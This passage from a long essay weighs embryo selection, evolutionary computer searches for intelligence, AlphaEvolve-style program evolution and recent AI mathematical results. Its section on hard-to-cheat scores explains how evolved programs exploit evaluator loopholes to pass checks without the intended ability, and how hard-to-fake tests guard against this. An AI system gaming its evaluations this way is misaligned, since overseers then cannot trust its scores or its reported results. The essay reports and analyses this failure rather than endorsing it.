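Karavani and colleagues tested such calculations with simulated embryos. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, generated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs, and ranked them by a score that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. The top embryo's predicted IQ was about 3 points above the average of its siblings. With five embryos, the usual number from a round of IVF, the gain fell to about 2.5 points. The gain grows with the square root of the variation explained, so a score that explained four times as much would only double the gain.

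Parents would often gain even less, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the same can happen to the next best. Branwen estimated the effect of these losses from the records of two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 points before these losses, but the expected gain was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

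The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues' formula gives a range of about 29 points either side of the prediction for a score that explains 4.3 percent of the variation. Even with perfect knowledge of the genetic effects, the range would be 13 to 19 points either side.

They also examined 28 real families with about ten grown-up children each. Genetic scores for height, which are more accurate than those for IQ, identified the tallest child in only seven families, compared with about three expected from guessing. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that in five families, the child with the highest score was shorter than the family's average. Such errors matter greatly to parents with one child but much less to a breeder with thousands of animals, because they largely average out.

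### How accurate the scores have become

Polygenic scores can predict up to 11 percent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025). A newer score explains 16.4 percent of the variation in people's results on a reasoning test (*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, 2026).

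Such figures can make a polygenic score look more useful than it is, because they partly reflect upbringing. Suppose a variant makes parents more likely to read to their children. Children who inherit it will tend to do better at school, but so will siblings who don't, because their parents read to them too. The variant predicts which families' children do well, but it is useless for choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains that researchers can remove this effect by comparing siblings, because each sibling inherits a random selection of their parents' variants.

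The 2026 score kept most of its accuracy in 4,642 pairs of siblings. A one-standard-deviation difference in the score went with a difference in test results of 0.406 standard deviations among unrelated people and 0.355 between siblings. The sibling figure implies that the best of ten embryos would gain 0.355 × 15 × 1.54/√2, or about 5.8 IQ points. But the test had only 13 questions and took a few minutes, so its results contained a lot of random error. The researchers' correction for that error raises the sibling figure to 0.456 and the implied gain to about 7.4 points.

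The score is part of a commercial product, and its developers have not published exactly how they built it, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Lin and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy within families, using different scores and volunteers.

Critics of embryo screening get similar numbers. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay in the newsletter The Infinitesimal, calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by 6 points. It adds that a person's score changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart, so a gain of 6 points would be hard for one family to notice. A 6-point rise in a population's average would still show up on retesting, because changes between tests are as often down as up and average out across many people.

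No one has yet checked these predictions in adults. The oldest child selected as an embryo using polygenic scores is only about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, describes the procedure as experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from models.

### Selecting again and again

Choosing once among siblings will not produce anyone far beyond today's most intelligent people. Shulman and Bostrom expected it to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They estimated that choosing the best of ten in each generation would add less than 65 IQ points after five generations and less than 130 after ten (about 250 years), with smaller gains in later generations.

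They also described a way to do the same thing in a laboratory, which they called iterated embryo selection:

1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, and only then implant an embryo.

If the eggs and sperm matured in six months, ten rounds would take five years. The programme would need many donors at the start, because children of close relatives often inherit two copies of the same harmful mutation. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

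The polygenic score would also become less accurate over repeated rounds of selection. Many of the variants in it have no effect on the brain and help predict intelligence only because people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. Every time eggs and sperm form, chromosomes exchange pieces, which separates some of these variants. Branwen replies that researchers can keep updating their scores with new studies. That works when selection takes place over ordinary generations, but in iterated selection nobody grows up or takes a test between the first round and the last. By the tenth round, the scores might greatly overstate how intelligent the embryos would become.

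Branwen is sceptical of gene editing because each variant has a small effect and it is hard to tell which variants matter. A typical variant might add 0.2 IQ points, a clinic might be able to make five edits safely, and the chance that a given variant is the one that matters might be as low as 10 percent. The expected gain is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1 IQ points. Selection works better because it can change thousands of variants at once without anyone knowing which ones matter.

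### Side effects and the choice of test

Selecting for one trait can make another worse. A farmer who keeps hens in groups and breeds from those that lay the most eggs may also be selecting for aggression, because some of those hens may lay more by bullying their cage-mates. Geneticists have worried that variants for higher cognitive ability might raise the risk of autism or anorexia.

So far, the evidence is mostly reassuring. In the 2026 study, children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no more signs of autism than those with lower scores. When the researchers compared siblings on 19 common diseases, those with higher scores fared better on most, but only the difference for high blood pressure was clear. Branwen adds that a clinic could include disease risks in the score to avoid choosing embryos that did well on one trait but badly on another.

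These results describe people within the present range, where many differences may come from mutations that damage both brain and body. Removing such mutations would improve both. A breeder who had removed most of them would have to rely on other variants, and might then face trade-offs like those seen in guppies and flies.

A polygenic score is also an indirect measure, since it predicts results on a test that itself measures intelligence imperfectly. Hsu replies that a crude measure is good enough if it correlates with intelligence, and that test scores remain informative even near the top. A long-running study followed American children who were in about the top 1 percent for mathematics at age 13. As adults, the highest scorers among them were more likely than the lowest to have earned a doctorate, published research or registered a patent.

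Over the twentieth century, raw IQ scores rose by the equivalent of as much as 30 points in some cases, much too fast for genetic change to explain. This trend is called the Flynn effect. If people became that much more intelligent, better schooling and nutrition raised intelligence about six times as much as choosing the best of ten embryos would. If they didn't, scores can rise by 30 points without a similar rise in intelligence, and a breeder who selected for high scores could get the same result. Hsu leans towards the view that intelligence did rise, at least for skills that modern life exercises, and notes that American adults in 1900 had only about seven years of schooling on average.

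Here the breeder with a million years has an advantage over any clinic, because each generation can grow up, go to school and attempt problems that no earlier generation has seen. The breeder can change the tests whenever high scorers stop doing better at anything besides the tests.

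## Whether an evolutionary search for intelligence can be run on computers

Breeding people would produce only four generations a century, while a computer can run a generation of small programs in a second. If a programmer could repeat on a computer what natural selection did with animals, the result would not take a million years. But the search would have to find minds as good as ours before it found better ones, and that may take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

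### Two arguments from human evolution

Shulman and Bostrom examine two arguments that people could repeat evolution's success. Both start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that this can't have been extremely hard for an evolutionary process to do.

The argument from problem difficulty includes the further claim that engineers, who can plan ahead and use theories, shouldn't find it extremely hard to produce human-level intelligence either, whatever method they choose. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead includes the claims that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution and that doing so would produce human-level systems.

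The argument from problem difficulty doesn't require an estimate of computing power, but it assumes that engineers are about as good as evolution at this kind of problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman mentions supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people achieved and evolution did not. But a mouse can heal a wound and reproduce, and no engineer has built a machine that can do both. The success of present AI, which owes little to imitating evolution, is now better evidence of how engineers compare with evolution than either set of examples.

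Both arguments stop at the human level. To go further, the method also has to be extendible in Chalmers's sense.

### Adding up evolution's computing

Testing the variants is usually the most expensive part of an evolutionary search. When the variants are minds, testing them means running brains, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons a computer would have to simulate:

- About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Most insects have fewer, so this estimate is deliberately high.
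- Other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect it, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
- Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life, which takes as much work as simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.

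The cost of each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The table gives costs in arithmetic operations per second.

| Model | Operations per neuron | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

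Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. A total of 10³¹ would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. They may have divided by the same factor of a thousand twice.

The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed about 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest in November 2026, China's LineShine, performs 2.2 × 10¹⁸, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). AI data centres are much more powerful, though their arithmetic is less precise. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the largest known ones together have the power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI, the research group behind that figure, makes such comparisons in its *AI Chip Sales* database by counting 8-bit operations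 at peak speed. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second, so the data centres could perform about 3 × 10²². They would still be about 300 billion times too slow for even the least demanding simulation in the table.

### What a purpose-built search could leave out

A programmer could avoid some of evolution's inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they could not say which. The next table shows how long the search would then take if all those data centres worked on nothing else.

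| Orders of magnitude saved | Cheapest simulation | Most expensive simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 million years | 30 million billion years |
| 10 | 30 years | 300 billion years |
| 25 | A millionth of a second | 3 hours |

Whether computers could run an evolutionary search for intelligence depends almost entirely on how much less computation it would need than a simulation of natural evolution. Nobody knows how to estimate the total reduction, though some parts of it are easier to judge. Most of the neurons in such a simulation would belong to insects, which are not our ancestors. A search that needed only as many neurons as early humans had would reduce the computation by seven orders of magnitude. But a programmer who kept only a few lineages might discard the best one, because nobody could have known from the first nervous systems which lineage would produce us.

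Shorter tests would help too. A fruit fly lives for about 50 days, so a one-hour test that measured its abilities equally well would cut the computation by about three orders of magnitude. This works less well for minds like ours, which have to learn for years before a test can show what they are capable of.

The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. If a search needed a world that was accurate down to the atom, no conceivable computer could run it. Robots in the real world would not need a simulation, but they could not live faster than animals, and Shulman and Bostrom think such a search might take millions of years. They consider it more plausible that a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. Even so, they doubt that the computation saved would be enough for the argument from evolutionary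 algorithms to succeed.

The roboticist Alan Winfield estimated the energy that evolution used by tracing our ancestors back to single cells. His minimum was about 8,000 exajoules, according to Elektor's *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?*. That is about 15 times all the energy that people used in 2010. But the estimate covers what living bodies consumed, and a computer might need far more or far less.

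### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these figures hold only if one run of evolution is enough. If only one in a billion planets with life produced human-level intelligence, a programmer would have to repeat the search about a billion times, which would cancel nine orders of magnitude of savings.

Sonar and intelligence both evolved on Earth, but Shulman accepts this as evidence only that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. A civilisation could arise on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar on ours is evidence that it evolves fairly easily. But every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens.

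Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers in some group, such as everyone who lives in a civilisation. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for theories in which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Before looking at their room numbers, people who use only the self-sampling assumption consider heads and tails equally likely. Those who add the self-indication assumption consider tails 100 times as likely, because it would create 100 times as many people. Learning that one's room is among the first ten favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone would be in those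 rooms after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails. People who use only the self-sampling assumption would then consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, while those who add the self-indication assumption would consider them equally likely.

Suppose a million planets have life. One theory says that intelligence evolves on a tenth of them, producing 100,000 civilisations, and another says that it evolves on a thousandth, producing 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence favours neither theory, because everyone in a civilisation would see the same thing on both. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours the first theory by a factor of 100.

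The self-indication assumption therefore strongly supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. But it can overwhelm almost any contrary evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like them should be certain that they live in one. Many philosophers regard that as a reason to reject the assumption, and those who do have to look for evidence in the details of Earth's history.

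### What clever animals rule out

Crows make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses also use tools and have good memories. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so their intelligence and ours evolved largely separately.

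The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not that we will find clever animals anywhere else. Crows and octopuses are therefore evidence that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to tool use without extraordinary luck. They do not rule out luck in several other places:

- **Before the lineages separated:** the worm-like ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps some less visible feature that made intelligence possible later. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.
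- **Shared surroundings:** the clever animals all evolved on the same planet. Crows and elephants may also owe their opportunity to the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs.
- **After the crow's level:** human-level intelligence evolved only once. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so, as humans may have done by driving their closest relatives extinct.

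An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not develop much further, just as making a chess program better at chess could not turn it into a scientist.

The timing of our evolution gives a further clue. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to open several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about people who open every lock in time, even a lock that takes a million years on average will seem to have opened within about 20 minutes. The hard locks will all appear to have taken about the same time, and roughly that much time will be left at the end.

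Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, then among planets where it evolves, the share where it evolves as early as it did on Earth would be about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That is about a fifth for seven steps but only 1 percent for twenty, so there were probably few hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one came after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

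This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Seven steps with one-in-a-million odds each would fit the timing as well as seven with one-in-ten odds. But some of the hardest steps may not matter to a programmer, because a programmer does not have to evolve cells or bodies before evolving minds.

### What became of Cotra's forecast

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate to forecast when AI would transform the world. She multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ operations a second, for a total of 10⁴¹ operations. Computing for a year at the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, so the two estimates nearly agree.

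Cotra treated the evolutionary figure as an upper bound and also considered smaller estimates. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists these as 10²⁷ operations based on what a human brain does in a lifetime, 10³³ based on the human genome, and 10³² to 10³⁷ based on training a neural network. A weighted average of all the estimates put human-level AI in about the 2050s.

Cotra's forecast now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error to the forecast's assumptions about growth rather than its biology. Cotra expected the computing available for training, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The largest error was in how fast the methods would improve. They became about 200 percent more efficient each year, instead of the expected 30 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study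 of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030. The evolutionary estimate had little effect on the forecast, which hardly changes if one keeps only the most plausible estimate based on the human brain.

Nobody has tested the evolutionary estimate by running such a search, but training today's models takes far less computing than it assumes. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the computing available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, not counting better methods. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a 500-trillionth of Cotra's figure. Cotra was therefore probably right to treat evolution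 as an upper bound. However, these models learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved, so their success does not show that a search could reach the same level with so little computing and no human text.

### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Developers train these models mainly by gradient descent. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its error is a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, the computer calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

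In a network with a single weight w, the error might be (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so increasing w lowers the error. If each step is a tenth of the slope's size, w moves to 0.6 and then to 1.08, and the error falls from 9 to 5.76 and then to 3.69. An evolutionary search would change w at random, measure the error and keep the change if the error fell.

The random method is only a little slower with one weight, but with a million, nearly all of a random change goes in directions that don't affect the error. The part that does affect it is typically about 1/√1,000,000, or a thousandth, of the whole step, and half the time it increases the error. Even the best of a thousand random steps makes only about 0.3 percent of the progress of an equally long step in the best direction. Calculating that direction takes only a few times as much work as running the network once.

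Gradient descent works only if a tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the error. It can't be applied directly to the text of a computer program, where changing one character may stop the program from working. It also normally leaves the network's layout as the designer chose it. An evolutionary search needs only a score, so it can change anything it can copy and test.

Evolutionary search on computers and gradient descent both avoid the biological constraints that limited our ancestors, such as the need to feed an animal and fit its head through a pelvis. Gradient descent does not keep or discard whole variants as a breeder does. It shows that a search guided by more information than a score can use many orders of magnitude less computation, but it is not the kind of search that Shulman and Bostrom set out to estimate.

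### Programs that evolve with a language model's help

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, combines gradient descent with evolutionary search. A large language model, already trained by gradient descent, supplies the mutations for an evolving population of programs. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains, and only the programs change.

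Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a simple program, some advice and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program.
2. The system chooses some of the better programs, and the language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
4. The best versions join the population, and the cycle repeats.

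If the system kept only the highest scorers, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher.

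For many problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for a solution instead of programs that output one directly. Each program might run for 100 seconds to improve on the best solution so far. Programs that searched widely could do best early on, then give way to programs that made small refinements. One slow request to the language model could therefore lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

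AlphaEvolve was tested on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in some. For one problem in the geometry of finite grids, it found a new construction. A second AI system then proved that the construction worked, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Human help improved AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, it had to make a certain kind of set as small as possible, and it did poorly without hints. When the researchers told it that a much smaller set was possible, it immediately did better and eventually matched the best known size. They concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding overlooked combinations of standard ideas but probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight. That judgement was about one system in 2025, and other AI systems have since proved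 theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists practical results from the system's first year. The system reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent and designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. It also proposed an unusual circuit that Google built into its next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's temporary memory, a task that had taken people months.

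Other researchers have applied the same approach to new problems or changed how the search works. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* looks for grids that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns, and improves on earlier results. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) finds that a shortage of good ideas could hold back the search, and gets better results by having the system research a problem before changing the code.

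*AgentDiscover* (2026) describes how some newer systems also let the AI decide what to select. In Vesper, an AI agent can consult the record of earlier programs, but a fixed rule still chooses which program it will alter. In Meta-Harness, which evolves the software around a language model, the agent reads every earlier version with its scores and decides what to change. AgentDiscover gives the agent control of the whole search and periodically clears its working record, partly to help it find new ideas. A separate program still does the scoring.

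These systems are very different from blind evolution. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions from a small language model, while AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands from a large one. Better mutations cut the number of trials about a thousandfold, though each trial took more computation. The results also show that selection can produce better solutions than any that people had published. But the programs are specialized, like the rats that Tryon bred for one maze. Finding a better chip circuit does not itself produce a more intelligent system, even if the circuit later helps somebody to train one.

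### Scores that are hard to cheat

A program can get a high score without having the ability the score is supposed to measure. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a function that drops below zero at 0.05 can still pass.

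A test that works well for a small search may fail for a larger one, because the larger search is more likely to find such loopholes. If one variant in a million can exploit a flaw in the evaluator, a search that tests a thousand variants will probably miss it, but a search that tests ten million will almost certainly find it. Selection will then copy that variant instead of lower-scoring programs that don't exploit the flaw, so even a very rare loophole can dominate the results.

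A fixed list of questions is an especially easy test to pass, because a program can store the answers. Using new questions prevents this, as does testing a method on a wide range of cases. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that worked for every prime number, so they scored each program on many large primes. They also found that programs generalised better when they showed the system earlier solutions only for small cases, apparently because this encouraged more fundamental ideas.

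Formal proofs are even harder to fake. A program such as Lean checks every step, so a candidate can't pass by sounding convincing, though people still have to make sure that it has proved the theorem they meant. Contests such as chess are also demanding tests. They get harder as a program's opponents improve, so scores don't reach a ceiling as they did in Tryon's maze.

But even a perfect proof checker tests only the ability to write proofs, just as a chess tournament tests only chess. For qualities such as good judgement, nobody has an evaluator that is quick, cheap to run and hard to cheat. Like the breeder, a programmer could combine many tests and keep changing them, for example by adding unsolved problems whose solutions people can check. A program that kept doing well on unfamiliar problems in many fields would be unlikely to be cheating. The search would also be much slower, because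 a faster computer can't speed up some of the most informative tests, such as running a laboratory for a year.

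## Whether AI progress has slowed at the human level

Nobody has evolved a human-level mind on a computer, but AI companies have trained models that equal or surpass the best people at several kinds of thinking. If human intelligence were close to a general ceiling, progress should have slowed as these models approached the level of the best people and stopped soon after.

### Chess and Go

On chess's Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, at 2882. A program had reached the beginner's level by about 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since, and by 2020 the best program had reached 3558. At that rating it should score about 98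 percent against Carlsen at his best.

Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year before reaching the human record and about 47 a year after passing it. The comparison is inexact because the early rating is a rough estimate and the later ones come mostly from games between programs. Programmers needed ever more computing power to keep up this pace, both before and after programs passed the human level.

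Even the best human chess players had not reached the limit of what people could do. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players over four decades. The quality of play rose substantially when personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and again when chess programs began to use deep neural networks. Players' brains had not changed, but the players had better opponents to learn from.

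Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts (2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in human games, so it might only have been recombining what people already knew. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with the rules and random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. After 40 days it won 89 out of 100 games against a stronger version of AlphaGo, which had started from human games and beaten leading professionals 60 times without a loss.

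DeepMind also trained a similar network only to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was playing better Go. AlphaGo Zero went far beyond human level because it learned from winning, while imitating people had kept the other network close to their level. So when a system stops improving near the human level, the cause may be how its developers trained it rather than a limit on intelligence.

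These games show that the best human players are well below the peak at chess and Go. Someone who believes in a general ceiling can answer that board games reward calculation, at which machines were always likely to win. That objection is weaker for mathematical research.

### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest set of problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as ASCII.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, also reports. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they have to level off even if the models keep improving, as scores did in Tryon's maze.

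Problems that no person has solved are a better test. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), this was the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, but human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, had been unsolved since 1859. In August 2026, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude tried and failed to prove it, but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis was no closer to a solution, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it together by 2050, according to Hindustan Times'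 *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude.

In six months, AI went from producing a result that people quickly improved on to producing one that people had failed to reach in 167 years. If there were a ceiling near the human level, we would expect progress to slow instead, with each step past the best mathematicians harder than the one before.

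Two other results from November give an unusually exact measure of how close people had come to a proven limit. The standard school method for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps when each has n rows and n columns. Since 1969, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. According to Root.cz (2026), a Czech technology site, OpenAI's AI reached 2.25 and proved that no method can go lower in the same model of computation. People had already covered about 84 percent of the distance from 3 to that limit.

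People had done less well on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The classical fast method takes about n log n steps, and no one had improved on that for more than 60 years. The new method takes about n√(log n) steps, again with a proof that nothing better is possible in that model. For 69 billion numbers, the logarithm is about 36 and its square root 6, so the new method takes about a sixth as many steps, apart from constant factors. Until the limits were proved, people could not tell that they were well short of the limit on this problem but fairly close to it on the other.

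### Who supplied the ideas

Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas to their claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a length of √X, which is a thousand transformations when X is a million. Alpöge is not yet an expert in some of the mathematics that Claude supplied, and says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

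OpenAI's researchers gave their model much less guidance for the hundreds of results they released on October 6. *New Math from OpenAI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt that told it to solve each problem, including open ones. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

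Despite its length, the Riemann proof probably did not consist mostly of checking millions of separate cases, because such a proof would not normally shrink as much as this one did. It first ran to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6 percent (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

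Most experts who have commented on these proofs see new ideas in them. In the Globes article *Approaching super-intelligence*, Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI company and so has a stake in the subject, said that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used to prove VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are generalisations of matrices. A framework that is useful for several results is harder to explain as luck than a solution to one problem.

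But mathematicians have not finished working out what the proofs contain. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed by computer that every step of the Lean proof is valid, and began a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements that it takes from the Lean proof or leaves for later. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes many AI-written papers as almost impenetrable. It may take years to separate the new ideas from clever combinations of old ones, although many discoveries by human mathematicians also combine old ideas.

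### Faster thinking and better thinking

A machine can surpass people by doing more of the same kind of thinking, if it is faster, remembers more, or runs as thousands of copies. It can also surpass them by thinking better, so that it finds things a person would miss in the same number of steps. The learning-efficiency claim is consistent with the first advantage but implies that the second would be small.

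Copies are most useful when somebody can check the answers. Suppose a mathematician has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof in a year. A thousand independent copies would together have a 63 percent chance, and a proof checker could identify the successful copy. If the mathematician's chance were one in a billion, the thousand copies would together have only about a one in a million chance. Copies would also be much less useful for giving advice, because nobody could quickly tell which of the thousand answers was best.

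The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* suggests that OpenAI succeeded with Erdős's conjecture by trying many problems until it solved one. It also notes that a mathematician got an older, public model to reproduce the result. This is a good reason to doubt that the newer model was much better than the older one, but it does not explain why the generations of mathematicians who had tried the problem had not found the answer.

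The October results are harder to explain by wide search alone. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 families of them, with each solution taking an average of three hours' worth of computing. If each family counts as one success, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems it tried. Its chance of solving a typical problem was therefore far above one in a billion, even though specialists had failed to solve many of them.

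The low cost of an earlier set of results also suggests that more than speed was involved. In August, OpenAI's model solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, another of Mowshowitz's posts. If a million tokens cost $20, each solution took about ten million tokens, or 7.5 million words. A person thinking at the speed of ordinary speech would need about five months of full-time work to think that many words. If a million tokens cost $2, the person would need about four years. Mathematicians have spent longer than that on famous problems without solving them. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, and OpenAI spent far more elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* mentions millions of dollars of computing for the Millennium Problems.

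Memory may explain more than speed does. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and a model that has read about every branch is more likely to find such a connection than a specialist in one. A patient person with a good library could learn the same facts, but would first have to know which books to read. An advantage in memory can therefore look exactly like better thinking from the outside. The distinction matters less to the breeder than to Chollet. A population that could remember all of mathematics would score far above us on any ordinary test of intelligence.

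### Learning unfamiliar games

A model working on a proof can draw on all of its training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions built by Chollet and colleagues, tests how well a system learns something new. Its results support two very different assessments of the same models.

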